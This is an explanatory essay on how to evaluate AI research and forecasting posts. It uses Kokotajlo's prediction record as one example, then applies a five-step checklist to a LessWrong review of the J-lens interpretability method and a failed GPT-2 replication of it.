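In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo about how his predictions turned out. He had correctly expected chatbots to develop into systems that write notes to themselves and then into agents that use computers. He was wrong to think that developers would get there by training models on games such as Diplomacy. He also wrongly expected new chip factories to open sooner and AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political territories.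 When Collier asked how much this record should make her believe his later scenario, *AI 2027*, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." That seems about right, because the record is a reason to read *AI 2027* carefully, but the scenario contains many more steps that nobody has seen happen.

### Judging a new post

Someone who has just found a post can work through these steps, most of which take a few minutes:

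1. **Identify the kind of claim.** Many posts make several, so separate them. The strongest evidence often supports the least interesting claim.
2. **Look for code or a proof.** Check whether you could run the code on a model you have access to. For an argument, look for definitions precise enough to apply to a case the author did not choose. For a forecast, look for dates and probabilities.
3. **Read the strongest critical comment.** It may be far down the page. See whether the author answered it, and whether the answer changed the post.
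4. **Search for later critiques.** Try the title, the name of the technique and the author's later posts. Then check that the critique tests the claim the author actually made.
5. **Discount the score.** Use it to estimate how many people noticed the post. The glitch-token post became one of the ten highest-scoring posts in LessWrong's history, and even a reader who thought it was great could not understand why.

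The 2026 LessWrong post *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* is a good test case. It examines the paper in which Gurnee and colleagues introduced the J-lens. They argued that a language model holds a small, changing set of unspoken words for the concepts it is currently reasoning with, and that the J-lens can read them.

The post makes the first step easy by separating the main claims of the research. One scientific claim is that models store some intermediate results in a "cognitive space". Another claim, about method, is that both the logit lens and the J-lens can find this space, and that the J-lens does it better. A third is that the J-lens is useful in practice. The post also reports its own finding, which it calls preliminary. When the model is given an ambiguous sentence, the lens shows words such as the Chinese for "what does this mean", and these seem to affect how the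 model processes the sentence.

The post does well on the second step. It reproduces the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, which comes from a different developer and has weights anyone can download. According to a commenter, Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, already offered J-lenses to try. A sceptical reader could therefore look at some readings without writing much code.

One commenter noted that the J-lens finds what a model is representing and should not be expected to reveal how the model calculated it. This is consistent with the post, but it rules out some conclusions an enthusiastic reader might draw.

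A later LessWrong post poses a more serious challenge to the claim that the J-lens is better. It reports a failed replication on GPT-2, in which the J-lens did worse than the other lens at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium version. The J-lens still did worse with more data and different settings.

But there are two reasons for caution. First, nostalgebraist developed the logit lens on GPT-2, where it works much better than on some other models, so GPT-2 leaves little room for improvement. Qwen also has about 200 times as many parameters as the small version of GPT-2. Second, the critics score the lenses by how highly each one ranks certain words. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) cautions that J-lens readings are not direct measurements of the model's prediction for the next word. If a lens scores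 well by predicting that word, the J-lens may score badly for showing something else, as Gurnee and colleagues designed it to do. Readers need to know which words the critics used before deciding how much weight to give the result.

These claims don't look equally secure once karma is set aside. It is reasonable to believe that the J-lens gives meaningful readings on at least one large model that Anthropic did not build. Whether it beats the logit lens probably depends on the model and on what one wants to measure, so anyone planning to use it should run both. The claim about a cognitive space is the most interesting, but it needs the most further work because the same readings might fit other descriptions of what the model is doing. The finding about ambiguous sentences needs follow-up before anyone cites it as a result.
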